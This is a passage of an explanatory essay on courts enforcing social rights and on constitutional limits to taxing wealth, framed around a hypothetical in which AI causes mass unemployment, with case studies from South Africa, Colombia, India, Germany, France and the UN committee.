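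Most municipalities then set aside money for people in desperate need, which officials called a "Grootboom allocation". The community itself gained less. ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom*, a summary by a network of human rights groups, reports that the claimants received basic amenities through a settlement before the hearing. It also reports that the results for them were disappointing and that they had to go back to court. Irene Grootboom still had no proper house when she died in 2008.

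*Treatment Action Campaign* (2002) was far more successful. The government could get nevirapine, a drug that can stop a mother from passing HIV to her baby at birth, free for five years. But it planned to supply the drug only at certain pilot sites and to spend a year setting them up, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Minister of Health and Others v Treatment Action Campaign and Others*. Campaigners sued in August 2001. In July 2002 the Court ruled in their favour and ordered the government to make the drug available at public hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors and extend testing. ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)* cites an estimate that the judgment saved tens of thousands of lives.

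The claimants had several advantages. The drug was free and doctors could give it in a single dose, so the government could not easily argue that it lacked the money. They also had a national movement that could protest in the streets and monitor whether clinics complied. Even so, the Court refused to recognize a minimum core, so South Africans cannot sue for a fixed basic amount of health care.

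The judges applied the same view to water in *Mazibuko* (2009). Johannesburg gave each household 6,000 litres free a month. In Phiri, a part of Soweto, it installed prepaid meters that cut off the supply when the free water ran out. The allowance came to 25 litres per person per day in a household of eight, and half that in a household of sixteen. Five residents sued. An appeal court ordered 42 litres a day for each member of a registered poor household (Streicher 2009, *City of Johannesburg v L Mazibuko*), which would have raised the allowance for a household of eight to about 10,000 litres a month.

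The Constitutional Court overturned that order and upheld the meters. O'Regan (2009), in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*, reasoned that the government was better placed than a court to decide how much water was sufficient. Activists were dismayed, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*. However, the city had increased the free allowance for registered poor households during the case.

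A January 2025 ruling in South Africa bears more directly on mass job loss. The country pays a small monthly grant to working-age adults with almost no income. At the time, the grant was 370 rand (about $20), less than half of the official food poverty line. Campaigners challenged rules that kept eligible people out, including online-only applications and bank checks that treated any money a person received as income. The High Court in Pretoria found these rules unlawful and told the government to plan increases in both the grant and the income limit. The government asked for permission to appeal.

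### Colombia and India: courts that supervise

Colombia's Constitutional Court went much further in ruling T-025 (2004). Civil war had driven millions of people from their homes, and the Court kept receiving the same complaints about missing food aid, housing and schooling. It combined 108 cases, covering about 1,150 families, and declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", meaning that the whole system for helping displaced people was failing. It ordered the government to work out what its promises would cost, find the money and guarantee a basic minimum. It kept the case open for many years, holding public hearings and issuing dozens of further orders.

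*Beyond the Courtroom* (Rodríguez-Garavito, 2011) compared T-025 with two other large Colombian rulings and attributed its greater effect mainly to this supervision. Government spending on displaced people rose severalfold, and many more of them gained health insurance and schooling, but most remained poor and badly housed. A court can more easily make a ministry enrol children in school than make it create decent jobs in a weak economy.

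Ruling T-760 (2008) dealt with health insurance. The benefits package for poorer people covered only about half as much as the one for workers in formal jobs. Patients were filing well over 100,000 tutelas a year about health care, roughly half of them for treatment their insurer already owed them. The Court told the government to update the packages and merge them, first for children and later for everyone. The government had equalized them by 2012. Colombians have still filed around 200,000 or more health tutelas a year recently, partly because a right to the same treatment does not ensure that insurers provide it on time.

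India's Supreme Court reached the most people. In April 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained that people were starving in Rajasthan while the government stored tens of millions of tonnes of grain. India's constitution lists most social goals as principles that courts cannot enforce, so the group relied on the right to life. By November the Court had turned eight existing food programmes into legal entitlements. It ordered every state to give primary school pupils a cooked lunch with at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein on at least 200 days a year.

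The Court appointed commissioners to report on which states were obeying, and some states took years to comply. The school meals eventually reached about 120 million children, and in 2013 parliament put many of the entitlements into a National Food Security Act. The Court made officials carry out existing programmes with grain the state already had, just as free nevirapine had already been available in South Africa.

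### Germany's check on the calculation

The German case concerned unemployment benefits. From 2005, a single adult without enough income or savings received €345 a month plus rent and heating, a partner received €311, and a child under 14 received €207. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court found that all three amounts violated the constitution, though none was obviously too low.

In *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code of Social Law* (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to a minimum income from human dignity and the principle that Germany is a social state. The right covers physical survival and "a minimum participation in social, cultural and political life". Because the constitution sets no figure, judges can reject an amount only if it is evidently insufficient, but they can examine more closely how Parliament calculated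 it. Parliament must use a suitable method, establish the facts, follow the method consistently and publish its calculations.

Officials had started from what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, leaving out people on social assistance. The Court accepted this starting point but rejected their adjustments. They deducted money for furs, tailor-made clothes and gliders without knowing whether anyone in that group bought them. They cut the amount for electricity by 15% without evidence and left out education entirely. They set a younger child's benefit at 60% of an adult's without studying what children need, so it included nothing for school books or calculators.

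The judges gave parliament until the end of 2010 to redo the calculation, and let people with unusual continuing needs claim extra money immediately. They did not require higher benefits or back payments. Parliament raised the standard amount for single adults, by then €359 a month, to €364, and added help with school costs and children's activities. A critic could fairly call this a small gain for single adults after five years of litigation.

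The right has been more useful in later cases. In 2012 the Court found that benefits for asylum seekers, which had not risen since 1993, were evidently insufficient, and it set higher interim amounts itself. In 2019 it ruled that job centres could cut the standard benefit by 30% for people who refused work or training. It rejected the 60% and 100% cuts that the law then allowed, because the government had too little evidence that they worked.

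### Do constitutional rights raise spending?

Famous cases are a poor guide to the average effect of social rights, because lawyers remember the victories. Chilton and Versteeg instead studied the constitutions of nearly every country. Their published article covers 196 countries, according to its abstract, and an earlier draft with the details covers 186.

Chilton and Versteeg matched each country that had a constitutional right to education or health care, in a particular year, to a similar country without that right. A simple comparison could mislead, since countries with these rights spend a smaller share of national output on schools and health care, perhaps because poorer countries adopted the rights more often. They matched on income, growth, inflation, age, urbanization, democracy, war and previous spending. They also estimated how inclined each country was to adopt the right, based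 on its record on 87 common constitutional rights. This left 540 yearly observations for education and 886 for health care.

In the draft's main estimates, a right to education was associated with extra spending of 0.031% of output, and a right to health care with 0.023%. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

These are effects within a single year, and they could accumulate. If b is the effect in the first year and k is the fraction of one year's spending that carries over to the next, then after t years

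total effect = b(1 − k^t)/(1 − k)

For education, b is 0.031 and k is 0.934, which gives a rise in spending of about 0.23% of output after ten years. For health care, where k is 0.986, the rise is about 0.22%. The uncertainty also grows over time. Even if k is exactly right, the ten-year range for education runs from a fall of about 0.6% of output to a rise of about 1%. The study is therefore good evidence against a large, quick increase in spending, but it cannot rule out a moderate, slow one.

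Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, used data on 195 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found moderately strong evidence that a right to health raises public health spending, but no correlation between a right to social security and income inequality. The comparative chapter *Constitutional law meets comparative politics* also reports no correlation between how far courts protect welfare rights and how much welfare countries provide. Chilton, Eyzaguirre and Versteeg, in *Social rights scapegoating*, dispute the long-standing claim by Chilean politicians and academics that the constitution's limited social rights are partly to blame for inequality in Chile.

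### Who benefits from the cases

Courts may change who receives spending even if the total stays the same. Ferraz (2009) argues in *The right to health in the courts of Brazil* that the courts have shifted spending in the wrong direction. In the 1990s, HIV patients won a series of cases for new drugs. The Supreme Federal Tribunal then held that a judge choosing between a patient's life and "a financial and secondary interest of the state" must choose life. After that, a claimant needed little more than a doctor's prescription. Lawsuits against the state of Rio de Janeiro increased from one in 1991 to 1,144 in 2002 and 2,245 in 2005. Claimants won between 82% and nearly 100% of cases, depending on the court.

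Ferraz collected several studies of who these claimants were. In one, 74% of claimants lived in the three least vulnerable of six types of area in the city of São Paulo. In another, based on interviews with 160 successful claimants in São Paulo state, more than 80% had finished secondary school, compared with 39% of the state's population.

The state spent about R$400 million (roughly $200 million) in 2008 on court orders for some 35,000 people, or R$11,400 each. The federal government planned to spend about the same amount vaccinating all 3.2 million children born in Brazil each year against pneumococcal disease, at R$125 each, but had to delay full coverage because it lacked the money. Ferraz does not show that the lawsuits caused that delay, and he admits that nobody had properly measured what the state gave up to pay for them. But the comparison makes it plausible that poorer patients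 lost more from the orders than they gained. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts later reported that litigation was concentrating health spending on medicines, according to *Sanitation Rights, Public Law Litigation, and Inequality*.

He thinks better access to lawyers would not solve the problem. If every sick person could claim the most advanced treatment regardless of cost, the health service would run out of money. He would interpret the right as equal access to whatever the state can afford to offer everyone.

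Drawing on long fieldwork in Colombia and evidence from Hungary, Brazil and elsewhere, Landau argues that most enforcement of social rights has helped middle- or upper-class people. Courts protect civil servants' pensions or housing subsidies more often than they help people in slums. Individual orders go to people who know how to sue, and negative injunctions protect people who already have something to lose. He adds that judges sometimes favour the middle class to win political support.

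Landau proposes stronger remedies, especially structural injunctions. He opposes the gentler approach of scholars such as Cass Sunstein and Mark Tushnet, who want courts to identify violations and leave the remedy to politicians. Landau says this approach has hardly been used outside South Africa and has achieved little there. The German ruling is a partial counterexample because parliament did respond, but Landau is mainly concerned with countries whose legislatures and ministries work badly. In *A Response to David Landau* (2012), Tushnet attributes the middle-class advantage in individual cases to knowledge and access to lawyers, and doubts that campaign groups have enough resources to overcome it.

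Brinks and Gauri (2014) argue in *The Law's Majestic Equality?* that courts should be judged by their wider effects too, not mainly by who brings the cases and what those people win. They compare poor people's share of everyone who could benefit with their share of the population. In a 2012 version of the paper, they found that the effect favoured the poor in India and South Africa, was roughly neutral in Brazil and Indonesia, and strongly favoured the better-off in Nigeria.

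### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different people. Ferraz counts the patients who win individual orders, while Brinks and Gauri also count the people who benefit when a case changes policy. Suppose 10,000 patients win individual orders, and 20% of them are poor. Another case changes a policy that serves a million people, 70% of whom are poor. Across both groups, 69.5% of those who benefit are poor.

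Their method estimates who could benefit from a ruling, so it overstates what the courts achieved wherever officials ignored an order, as some Indian states did for years. The result also depends on a few very large cases. Without the school meals and nevirapine rulings, the results for India and South Africa would probably look much less impressive.

The studies also define "poor" differently. Biehl, Socal and Amon examined lawsuits for medicines in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, and found many low-income claimants, including very poor ones. They think the claim that well-off patients dominate the cases is largely false there. Ferraz cites a study in which half of the São Paulo claimants with public lawyers had household incomes below roughly one minimum wage, yet he places most of the group above the poorest 40% of Brazilians. A family could easily count as low-income in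 one study and as relatively advantaged in another. The actual mix of claimants may also differ between the two states.

Chilton and Versteeg compare the texts of constitutions, whether or not anyone enforces the rights in them. A separate study of 188 constitutions found that only 37 of the 75 that included social rights let people enforce them in court, according to one of its researchers in openDemocracy's *Legalizing economic and social rights won't help poor*. An unenforceable right is unlikely to change a budget, so averaging such rights with those that courts enforce in India or Colombia would hide any effect of the courts. Chilton and Versteeg also acknowledge that rights might redistribute spending without increasing it.

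The typical social rights case is still an individual claim, and this evidence doesn't show that such claims help the poor. The evidence is fairly consistent with the view that courts help poor people mainly when they change a policy that many poor people rely on, the state already has the means to carry out the change, and somebody keeps checking on compliance. Landau himself warns that it is very hard to tell whether courts have made the poor better off overall, since nobody knows what governments would have done without them.

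### A claim after AI takes the jobs

Suppose AI eliminates a third of a country's office jobs in three years. A 24-year-old trained as a bookkeeper but never found a permanent job, so she has not paid the contributions required for unemployment insurance. The constitution gives her rights to social security and to work, and judges can enforce both.

Her best argument is that the benefit system leaves her out. In *Grootboom* the Court found a housing programme unreasonable because it ignored people in desperate need, and the 2025 grant ruling applied similar reasoning to people without work. A court could order the government to include people who have never had a job. This would matter a great deal if AI mainly reduced hiring of young people.

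She could also challenge the amount of her benefit. Germany's flat-rate benefit assumes that people save a little each month for a new coat or fridge, which is harder after five years on it than after five months. If officials had based the amount on short spells of unemployment, a court could make them recalculate it. She could challenge penalties for not finding work, too. The German ruling of 2019 would give her a strong argument, because a cut meant to push someone into a job serves no purpose if there are no jobs.

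The right to work would help her less. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said in 2005 that this right is not an absolute right to obtain employment. She could demand access to training and job placement without discrimination, but a court is unlikely to order a bank to hire bookkeepers it does not need. People who still have jobs have more protection. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after it automated his job with AI. They relied on labour law, not a constitutional right to work. Rulings like this make replacing workers slower and more expensive, but they don't help people companies never hire.

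A shortage of public money would limit what a claimant could win in a poor country. In *Soobramoney* (1997), South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to order dialysis for a man with kidney failure because the hospital had too few machines and had rationed them fairly. A government that had lost tax revenue to foreign AI companies could make the same defence. That defence would be much less convincing in a country whose output had grown tenfold.

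Speed would also be a problem. The German ruling came in 2010, five years after the benefit began, and the new amounts applied from 2011. In Korinek and Suh's faster scenario, wages collapse within about three years. The Indian court acted much sooner by issuing interim orders, and a court facing mass unemployment would probably have to do the same.

If the claimant won everything she asked for, she would have a secure income, but the gap between her and the richest owners would hardly change. In the country of 100 workers, an extra 2% tax on income from capital would replace the old wages of the 30 people who lost their jobs, and the richest owner would still have nearly 590 times as much as each of them. The German method could even let the benefit fall behind, because it is based on the spending of the poorest households that are not on assistance. If AI pushed down those households' pay,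 the benchmark would fall however rich shareholders became. The claimant could respond that the same German judgment requires benefits to reflect society's stage of development, but judges have not interpreted that phrase as a fixed share of national income.

### Courts that have narrowed a gap

Courts sometimes order more equality. Colombia's T-760 ruling required the same health package for poor people and formal workers, which closed a gap between richer and poorer people in what their insurance covered.

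American state courts have done something similar for schools. In the late 1960s Beverly Hills spent $1,232 per pupil and Baldwin Park, a poorer district in the same county, spent $577, largely because local property taxes paid for schools. In *Serrano v. Priest*, a California judge ordered the state to reduce spending differences caused by local wealth to less than $100 per pupil, and the state's highest court upheld this in 1976. New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1990 that spending in poor cities must be substantially equal to that in rich suburbs.

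These rulings had lasting effects. Jackson, Johnson and Persico (2016) studied school funding reforms that followed court cases across the United States. They found that 10% more spending through all 12 years of school raised adult wages by about 7%, and that poor children gained most. But such orders may also turn voters against the taxes that fund schools. California voters capped property taxes in 1978, and the state's school spending fell behind the national average. Some economists blame the court's ruling for the cap, because rich districts no longer got much for the taxes they paid, though others disagree.

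No court appears to have ordered a government to narrow the overall gap in income or wealth. In the school and health cases, the state was already distributing the money or setting the entitlements, so judges could compare what it gave to different people, whereas a fortune from AI shares comes from a market. The bookkeeper can point to a benefit she needs and does not receive, but she cannot point to a legal rule that sets how much less the owner should have. A court would have to choose that figure and then impose taxes, a power that constitutions normally leave to parliaments. The owner could also invoke the right to property.

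Courts would have more say over how the income is shared if it went through the state first. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a public fund and pays residents a dividend. Its original plan gave larger payments to people who had lived there longer, but in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the US Supreme Court struck this down as unequal treatment, and Alaska paid everyone the same. If a government put a tenth of its country's AI shares into such a fund, judges could require equal dividends from that tenth. The rest would stay with its owners unless parliament taxed it.

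## How the right to property limits redistribution

If a parliament taxed the owners of AI heavily, the owners could challenge the tax in court, and in Europe they could invoke a human right to property. The two 1966 Covenants leave out the Universal Declaration's right to property because the states that drafted them could not agree on how far governments could restrict it or what compensation they would owe. The UN Committee can therefore support taxing the very rich without weighing their property rights under its own treaty.

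The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has to weigh property claims because the first article of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. The protocol was added in 1952, and nearly all of the Convention's 46 member states have accepted it. The article entitles "every natural or legal person", which includes companies, to "the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions". A state may take property only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. But the article also lets states enforce the laws they consider necessary to collect taxes.

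### How the European Court tests a tax

The European Court of Human Rights treats a tax as an interference with property that the state must justify. Under the test in *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the tax must be lawful, which means that people can find the rule and foresee its effects, and that the law protects them from arbitrary treatment. The tax must also serve the public interest, and the Court accepts parliament's view of this unless that view is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Finally, the tax must strike a fair balance between the community and the individual, which it fails to do if it puts an unreasonable burden on someone or fundamentally undermines their finances.

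This test gives states a lot of room. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the Duke of Westminster's trustees challenged a law that let tenants with long leases buy their houses, often for a price that left out the value of the building. The Court held that a transfer from landlords to tenants could serve social justice and so be in the public interest. Two years later the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases, rejected a complaint about Sweden's one-off 7% tax on life insurers' wealth.

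In *N.K.M.*, Hungary taxed severance pay more heavily than the right to property allows. A civil servant of 30 years lost her job in July 2011, and the state taxed her severance pay at 98% above 3.5 million forints (about €12,000). This took roughly half of the whole payment, when the general income tax rate was 16%. Hungary's own constitutional court had annulled an earlier version of the tax as excessive and punitive, but parliament re-enacted it with some changes and cut back the court's power to review taxes.

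The Strasbourg judges accepted that the tax had a legal basis, and that satisfying the population's "sense of social justice" was a legitimate aim when combined with protecting public money. They rejected the tax because it did not strike a fair balance between these aims and the applicant's right to property. It fell on a small group whom the state had just dismissed, took effect about ten weeks before the applicant left her job, and allowed no assessment of individual circumstances. It also took most of a payment that the law had promised her, just as she became unemployed.

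The Court said that the rate "cannot be decisive in itself". Three of the seven judges added that they voted for a violation largely because of the "very peculiar way" in which Hungary introduced and applied the tax. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Strasbourg rules that excessive tax rates offend A1P1* (2013) warned the very wealthy not to take too much comfort from such an unusual case. A billionaire could hardly claim similar hardship from a tax that parliament announced years in advance and applied to everyone with a comparable fortune.

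The case also shows that the right to property protects people who aren't rich. The Court counts severance pay and state pensions as possessions once the law entitles people to them. If AI left most people living on a public dividend, the same article would give them some protection against a sudden cut, though states would keep wide discretion to change the scheme.

### Germany: a flawed valuation and a disputed limit

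Germany's 1995 wealth tax ruling shows how a decision about bad drafting can end a tax. The law valued land at 1964 prices and shares at current ones, so someone who owned shares paid far more than someone whose building was worth the same. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2015), the German parliament's research service, the Federal Constitutional Court found that this violated the equality clause. Parliament could have fixed the problem by revaluing land, but it missed the Court's deadline. Germany has not collected the tax since 1997, although parliament never repealed the law.

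The Court also set out a limit that would apply even if property were valued better. A wealth tax had to leave the substance of the property intact, so the state could take only part of the income that such property normally yields. Under what lawyers call the half rule, the wealth tax and other taxes together should leave the owner with roughly half of that income.

The half rule matters because a small tax on wealth can be a large tax on income. If wealth earns a return r and the state taxes it at a rate w, the tax takes w/r of the income. A 2% tax takes 20% of the income from a fortune that earns 10%, 40% if it earns 5%, and all of it if it earns 2%. For the richest owner in the country of 100 workers, whose fortune earns 5%, a 2% minimum tax would satisfy the rule, but a wealth line that took three-quarters of her income from capital would not.

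It is doubtful whether the half rule still binds parliament. In his 1995 dissent, Judge Böckenförde argued that the constitution does not require a wealth tax to stay within the expected yield (reproduced by the politician Axel Troost in *Abweichende Position Wolfgang Böckenförde zum Halbteilungsgrundsatz bei der Vermögenssteuer*). Germany's highest tax court declined to apply the rule to income tax in 1998 (Haufe's *Aussetzung der Vollziehung*), and in 2006 the Constitutional Court itself held that the rule sets no general ceiling for income and business taxes. The question remains open for a new wealth tax. Becke writes in *Vermögensteuerrechtliche Zeitenwende* that lawyers and politicians have argued fiercely since 1995 over whether and how Germany could design one that is constitutional.

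### France: how a 75% tax failed and then passed

In 2012 President Hollande's government created a two-year tax that would have raised the top rate on earnings above €1 million to 75%. TheJournal.ie (2012) reported that it would have applied to about 1,500 people. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck it down that December because the tax ignored household income, on which France bases its income tax. A couple with a single salary of €1.2 million would have paid the tax, while a couple who earned €900,000 each would not.

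The Council did not decide whether 75% was too high. It rejected total rates of about 75% on some large company pensions and 68.2% on gains from share options, but left in place a 75.5% rate on anonymous bonds. The tax lawyer Daniel Gutmann, in CMS's *L'impôt confiscatoire au sens de la décision du Conseil constitutionnel n°2012-662 DC*, concludes that no single rate makes a tax confiscatory. He suggests that the Council tolerates higher rates on the top slice of an income than on the whole of it, and still higher rates where the aim is to fight tax evasion.

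The government then charged the tax to employers instead, at 50% on salaries above €1 million. Social contributions of about 25% brought the total to about 75%. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld this version in *Loi de finances pour 2014* (2013), partly because the tax was temporary and could not exceed 5% of a company's turnover. It also measured the burden differently, as a share of the salary and taxes combined. If an employer paid €100 of salary and €75 of tax, the burden was 75 out of 175, or 43%.

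Some limits remain however a tax is drafted. In a report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances*, Capus (2025) cites advice from 2013 that a top rate above two-thirds risks rejection, whatever the source of the income. The Council has since accepted 73.6% on some investment income. It is stricter on wealth taxes, and allowed a rate of 0.5% without a cap but 1.8% only with a cap that tied the total bill to the taxpayer's income.

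### The argument over the Zucman tax

The main legal problem for a French bill based on Gabriel Zucman's minimum tax was that it did not include the cap. The bill would have applied to people with more than €100 million, including shares in their own companies. If their income tax and certain other personal taxes came to less than 2% of their wealth, they would have paid the difference.

Its supporters argued that such fortunes earn 7% to 10% a year, so a 2% tax would slow their growth without shrinking them. Eva Sas, who presented the bill, told the Assembly that the tax would always leave anyone who paid it with at least €100 million, because it did not apply below that level (Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du jeudi 20 février 2025* (2025)). This was not quite true, because the 2% applied to the whole fortune. Someone with €101 million who had paid no other tax would have owed €2.02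 million and been left with €98.98 million. Phasing the tax in gradually would have fixed this.

Capus, who opposed the bill, gave a stronger reason to doubt it, which was that an average return does not help a founder whose company pays no dividends. The bill let taxpayers who had difficulty paying spread the tax over five years, and he took this as an admission that some could not pay from income. He added that the Council had never treated a high entry threshold as the main test of whether a tax was confiscatory. He is probably right about the case law, and Bastien Lignereux, a member of France's highest administrative court, also thinks a 2% rate would require a cap.

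But a cap would have defeated the tax's purpose. Suppose a founder owns AI shares worth €10 billion, receives no dividends and earns a salary of €1 million. A 2% wealth tax would cost her up to €200 million a year. France's existing tax on real estate wealth has a cap that limits a person's combined income and wealth taxes to 75% of income. The same cap would limit hers to €750,000. Parliament could not easily count the rise in her shares' value as income, because the Constitutional Council ruled in 2012 and 2013 that gains a taxpayer has neither realized nor had available cannot be counted as income when calculating such a cap.

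The dispute is about what "ability to pay" means. If the founder's shares rise by €1 billion in a year, she can afford €200 million in an economic sense, by selling some of the shares or borrowing against them. The German approach might allow for this, since it uses the yield one would normally expect. The French approach protects the people whose wealth grows fastest without producing income, including many AI founders. A law that let them defer the tax until they sold shares might have a better chance, but the state could wait decades for the money.

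The Assembly passed the bill in February 2025 and the Senate rejected it that June, so the Council never ruled on it. In October 2025 the Assembly also voted 228 to 172 against adding the tax to the 2026 budget. In *Pourquoi et comment taxer les plus riches*, Allègre and Timbeau (2026) propose an alternative wealth tax based on what they call economic and certain income.

### How investors contest taxes through arbitration

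Foreign investors can also challenge a tax under an investment treaty. More than 2,000 of these treaties are in force, and most let an investor from one country bring a claim against the other country's government before a panel of arbitrators, usually three. Investors typically argue that the tax amounts to expropriation without compensation, or that it breaks a promise of "fair and equitable treatment". The panel cannot repeal the tax, but it can order the state to pay damages, and the investor can then try to seize the state's commercial assets abroad.

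Two claims against Ecuador show that a company can successfully challenge a tax under one treaty but not another. In 2006 Ecuador began taking half of the extra revenue that oil companies earned when prices rose above a reference level, and in 2007 it raised its share to 99%. The American company Burlington relied on a treaty that excluded most tax complaints other than expropriation. Its panel found that even the 99% rate was not expropriation, because the business could still earn a return, although Burlington won compensation for Ecuador's later seizure of its oilfields. The French company Perenco could also claim unfair treatment under its treaty, and its panel accepted the 50% rate but not the 99% rate.

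Retroactive taxes are even riskier. In 2020 arbitration panels ruled against India in claims by Vodafone and Cairn over a tax on past transactions, and the following year India repealed the retroactive provision. The threat of a claim might also deter a poorer government from passing a tax it could successfully defend, since legal costs alone can reach millions of dollars.

A foreign AI developer with a data centre in a country could probably bring a claim against that country under an investment treaty. A developer that only sold subscriptions there from abroad might struggle to show that it had an investment to protect. American founders could not use treaty arbitration against the US government, because these treaties protect only foreign investors.

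### Whether a steep tax or public shares would survive

The outcome for AI would depend on the kind of measure:

| Measure | European Convention | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of two-thirds on large incomes from capital | Probably allowed | Close to the limit | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Yearly 2% tax on wealth, without a cap | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Disputed | Disputed for a federal tax |
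| Compulsory purchase of 10% of a company's shares at a fair price | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Taking 10% of the shares without payment | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |

A steep tax on AI profits would be safest if it applied only to future profits, gave companies time to prepare and used a clear threshold. Parliament would need a good reason to single out AI. Taxing unusually high profits in every industry would avoid that difficulty, as well as arguments about which companies count as AI companies.

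These limits leave considerable room for redistribution. Suppose the country of 100 workers taxed all 900 of its income from capital at two-thirds and shared the 600 equally, ignoring other taxes. A worker who owned nothing would have 7.0 and the richest owner 127. The richest owner would then have 18 times as much as that worker, compared with 361 times without the tax and about 28 times before AI. Property rights would therefore not stop a determined government from reversing the whole increase in this ratio, provided the tax did not drive capital abroad or shrink output.

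Compulsory public shares are harder to defend because they take the asset itself. The closest precedent from the European Court of Human Rights is *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), which concerned Britain's nationalization of aircraft and shipbuilding companies. The government paid owners what their shares would have been worth several years earlier, and the Court upheld this even though some companies had since become much more valuable. It said that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but not necessarily full market value.

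Compensating owners removes most of the redistribution. Buying a tenth of the richest owner's fortune at full value would cost the public 720, or 72% of a year's output, and she would have 720 in cash instead of the shares. The public would come out ahead only if the shares later rose in value by more than the cost of financing the purchase, or if the government paid less than they were worth.

A tax that people can pay in shares might let the state acquire part of a company when the right to property would prevent it from taking the shares outright. Zucman suggested this for owners who lack cash, though the French bill did not allow it. If a founder paid a 2% tax entirely in shares each year, the state would hold 18% of her original stake after ten years and about half after 35. iFRAP (2025), a French think tank that opposes the tax, calls this a form of expropriation. The objection is weaker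 if founders can choose to pay in cash, because the state is then collecting a tax debt. Capus raises practical problems that would remain, including who would manage the state's shares and what would happen when founders lost control of their companies.

The US Constitution sets no maximum rate for federal income tax. A federal wealth tax might count as a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states by population, so people in states with few large fortunes would face much higher rates. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress can tax gains that owners have not realized. When the government takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, which judges normally measure by market value.

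The US government can also obtain shares by agreement. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. An AI company that wanted public land, electricity or contracts might accept a similar deal, and would then find it hard to argue that the government had taken its property.

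## What UN treaty bodies can and cannot enforce

When a family wins a complaint against a government under the Covenant on social rights, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights publishes a finding and recommendations. If the government ignores them, the Committee can do little except ask again. The same is true of the recommendations from its regular reviews of each state. By contrast, an investor who wins an arbitration against a government can try to seize that government's assets abroad.

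### How the Committee reviews a state

GI-ESCR's *2024 Yearbook of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a guide by a campaign group, sets out the stages of a review. At every stage, a state that does nothing risks little more than bad publicity:

| Stage | What should happen | If the state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The state describes what it has done to fulfil each right | The report becomes overdue, and the Committee can review the state without one, but rarely does |
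| List of issues | The Committee asks for more information and the state replies in writing | The Committee relies more on campaign groups and UN agencies |
| Dialogue | Officials from several ministries answer questions in Geneva for six hours | The Committee can postpone the review or go ahead without them |
| Concluding observations | The Committee publishes its concerns and recommendations | The recommendations stay on record until the next review |
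| Follow-up | Within 24 months, the state reports on up to three urgent recommendations | The Committee gives it the grade "no response" |

Austria's latest review shows how slow reviews can be. The Committee last reviewed Austria in 2013. Austria had sent its next report by September 2024, but the Committee did not question its officials until November 2026. Austrian campaign groups submitted their own report beforehand, according to APA-OTS's *Armut und Hunger* (2026). Austria's ombudsman, Bernhard Achitz, also submitted written criticism and spoke to the Committee on 5 November. He complained that social rights lack constitutional status in Austria (APA-OTS's *Volksanwalt Achitz berichtet UN-Ausschuss über Österreichs Sozialhilfe/Mindestsicherung* (2026)).

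The Committee follows up only recommendations that are urgent and achievable within 24 months. A government could restore a benefit in that time, but narrowing the wealth gap would take much longer, so the Committee is unlikely to select a recommendation to narrow it. Follow-up is also weak for the recommendations it does select. In February 2026, 18 states were late with their follow-up reports, and the Committee had time to assess only two reports per session, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026).

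### How a complaint works

Mohamed Ben Djazia and Naouel Bellili rented a room in Madrid with their two small children. Ben Djazia had applied for public housing for more than a decade without success. After their lease ran out, the owner went to court, and the authorities evicted them in October 2013. In 2015 they complained to the Committee, which they could do because Spain had joined the Optional Protocol and they had already tried the Spanish courts.

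When the Committee registers a complaint, it can ask the state to prevent irreparable harm until the case is decided. States do not always comply. In 2018 Spain evicted another complainant, Maribel López Albán, and her six children despite such a request. The Committee later found that the eviction was a further violation, but it could not undo it.

The Committee next checks whether the complaint is admissible. It rejects complaints that lack enough evidence, concern events before the state joined the Protocol, or duplicate a case before another international body. It then asks whether the state acted reasonably. If the state directly restricted a right, the Committee may also ask whether the law allowed the restriction, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

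In June 2017 the Committee found that Spain had violated the family's right to housing. Spain had not shown that it had done all it could with its resources to rehouse them, or explained why Madrid's regional government sold public housing to investment companies when many people needed it. The Committee recommended that Spain help the family find a home, compensate them, and make its courts and social services work together before evictions.

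A state then has six months to report on what it has done. If it does too little, the Committee keeps the case open and asks for more information. A national court can sometimes go further. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to pay €600,000 to Ángela González Carreño, who had to sue again even though the UN committee on discrimination against women had upheld her complaint in 2014.

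By February 2026, the Committee had received almost 400 complaints and made 236 final decisions. It found a violation in 22 cases and no violation in three, rejected 31 as inadmissible and discontinued 180. At its session that month, it decided 42 complaints, all about housing. It discontinued 39, rejected one and ruled on the substance of only two, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026).

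The Committee may discontinue a case at a party's request or because it has lost contact with the complainant. Some of these cases may have ended well, for instance because the state postponed an eviction or found the family a home, but the totals do not separate them from cases in which people gave up. Delay probably makes people more likely to give up. One 2026 decision covered six complaints with case numbers from 2022 and 2023 (UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2026)).

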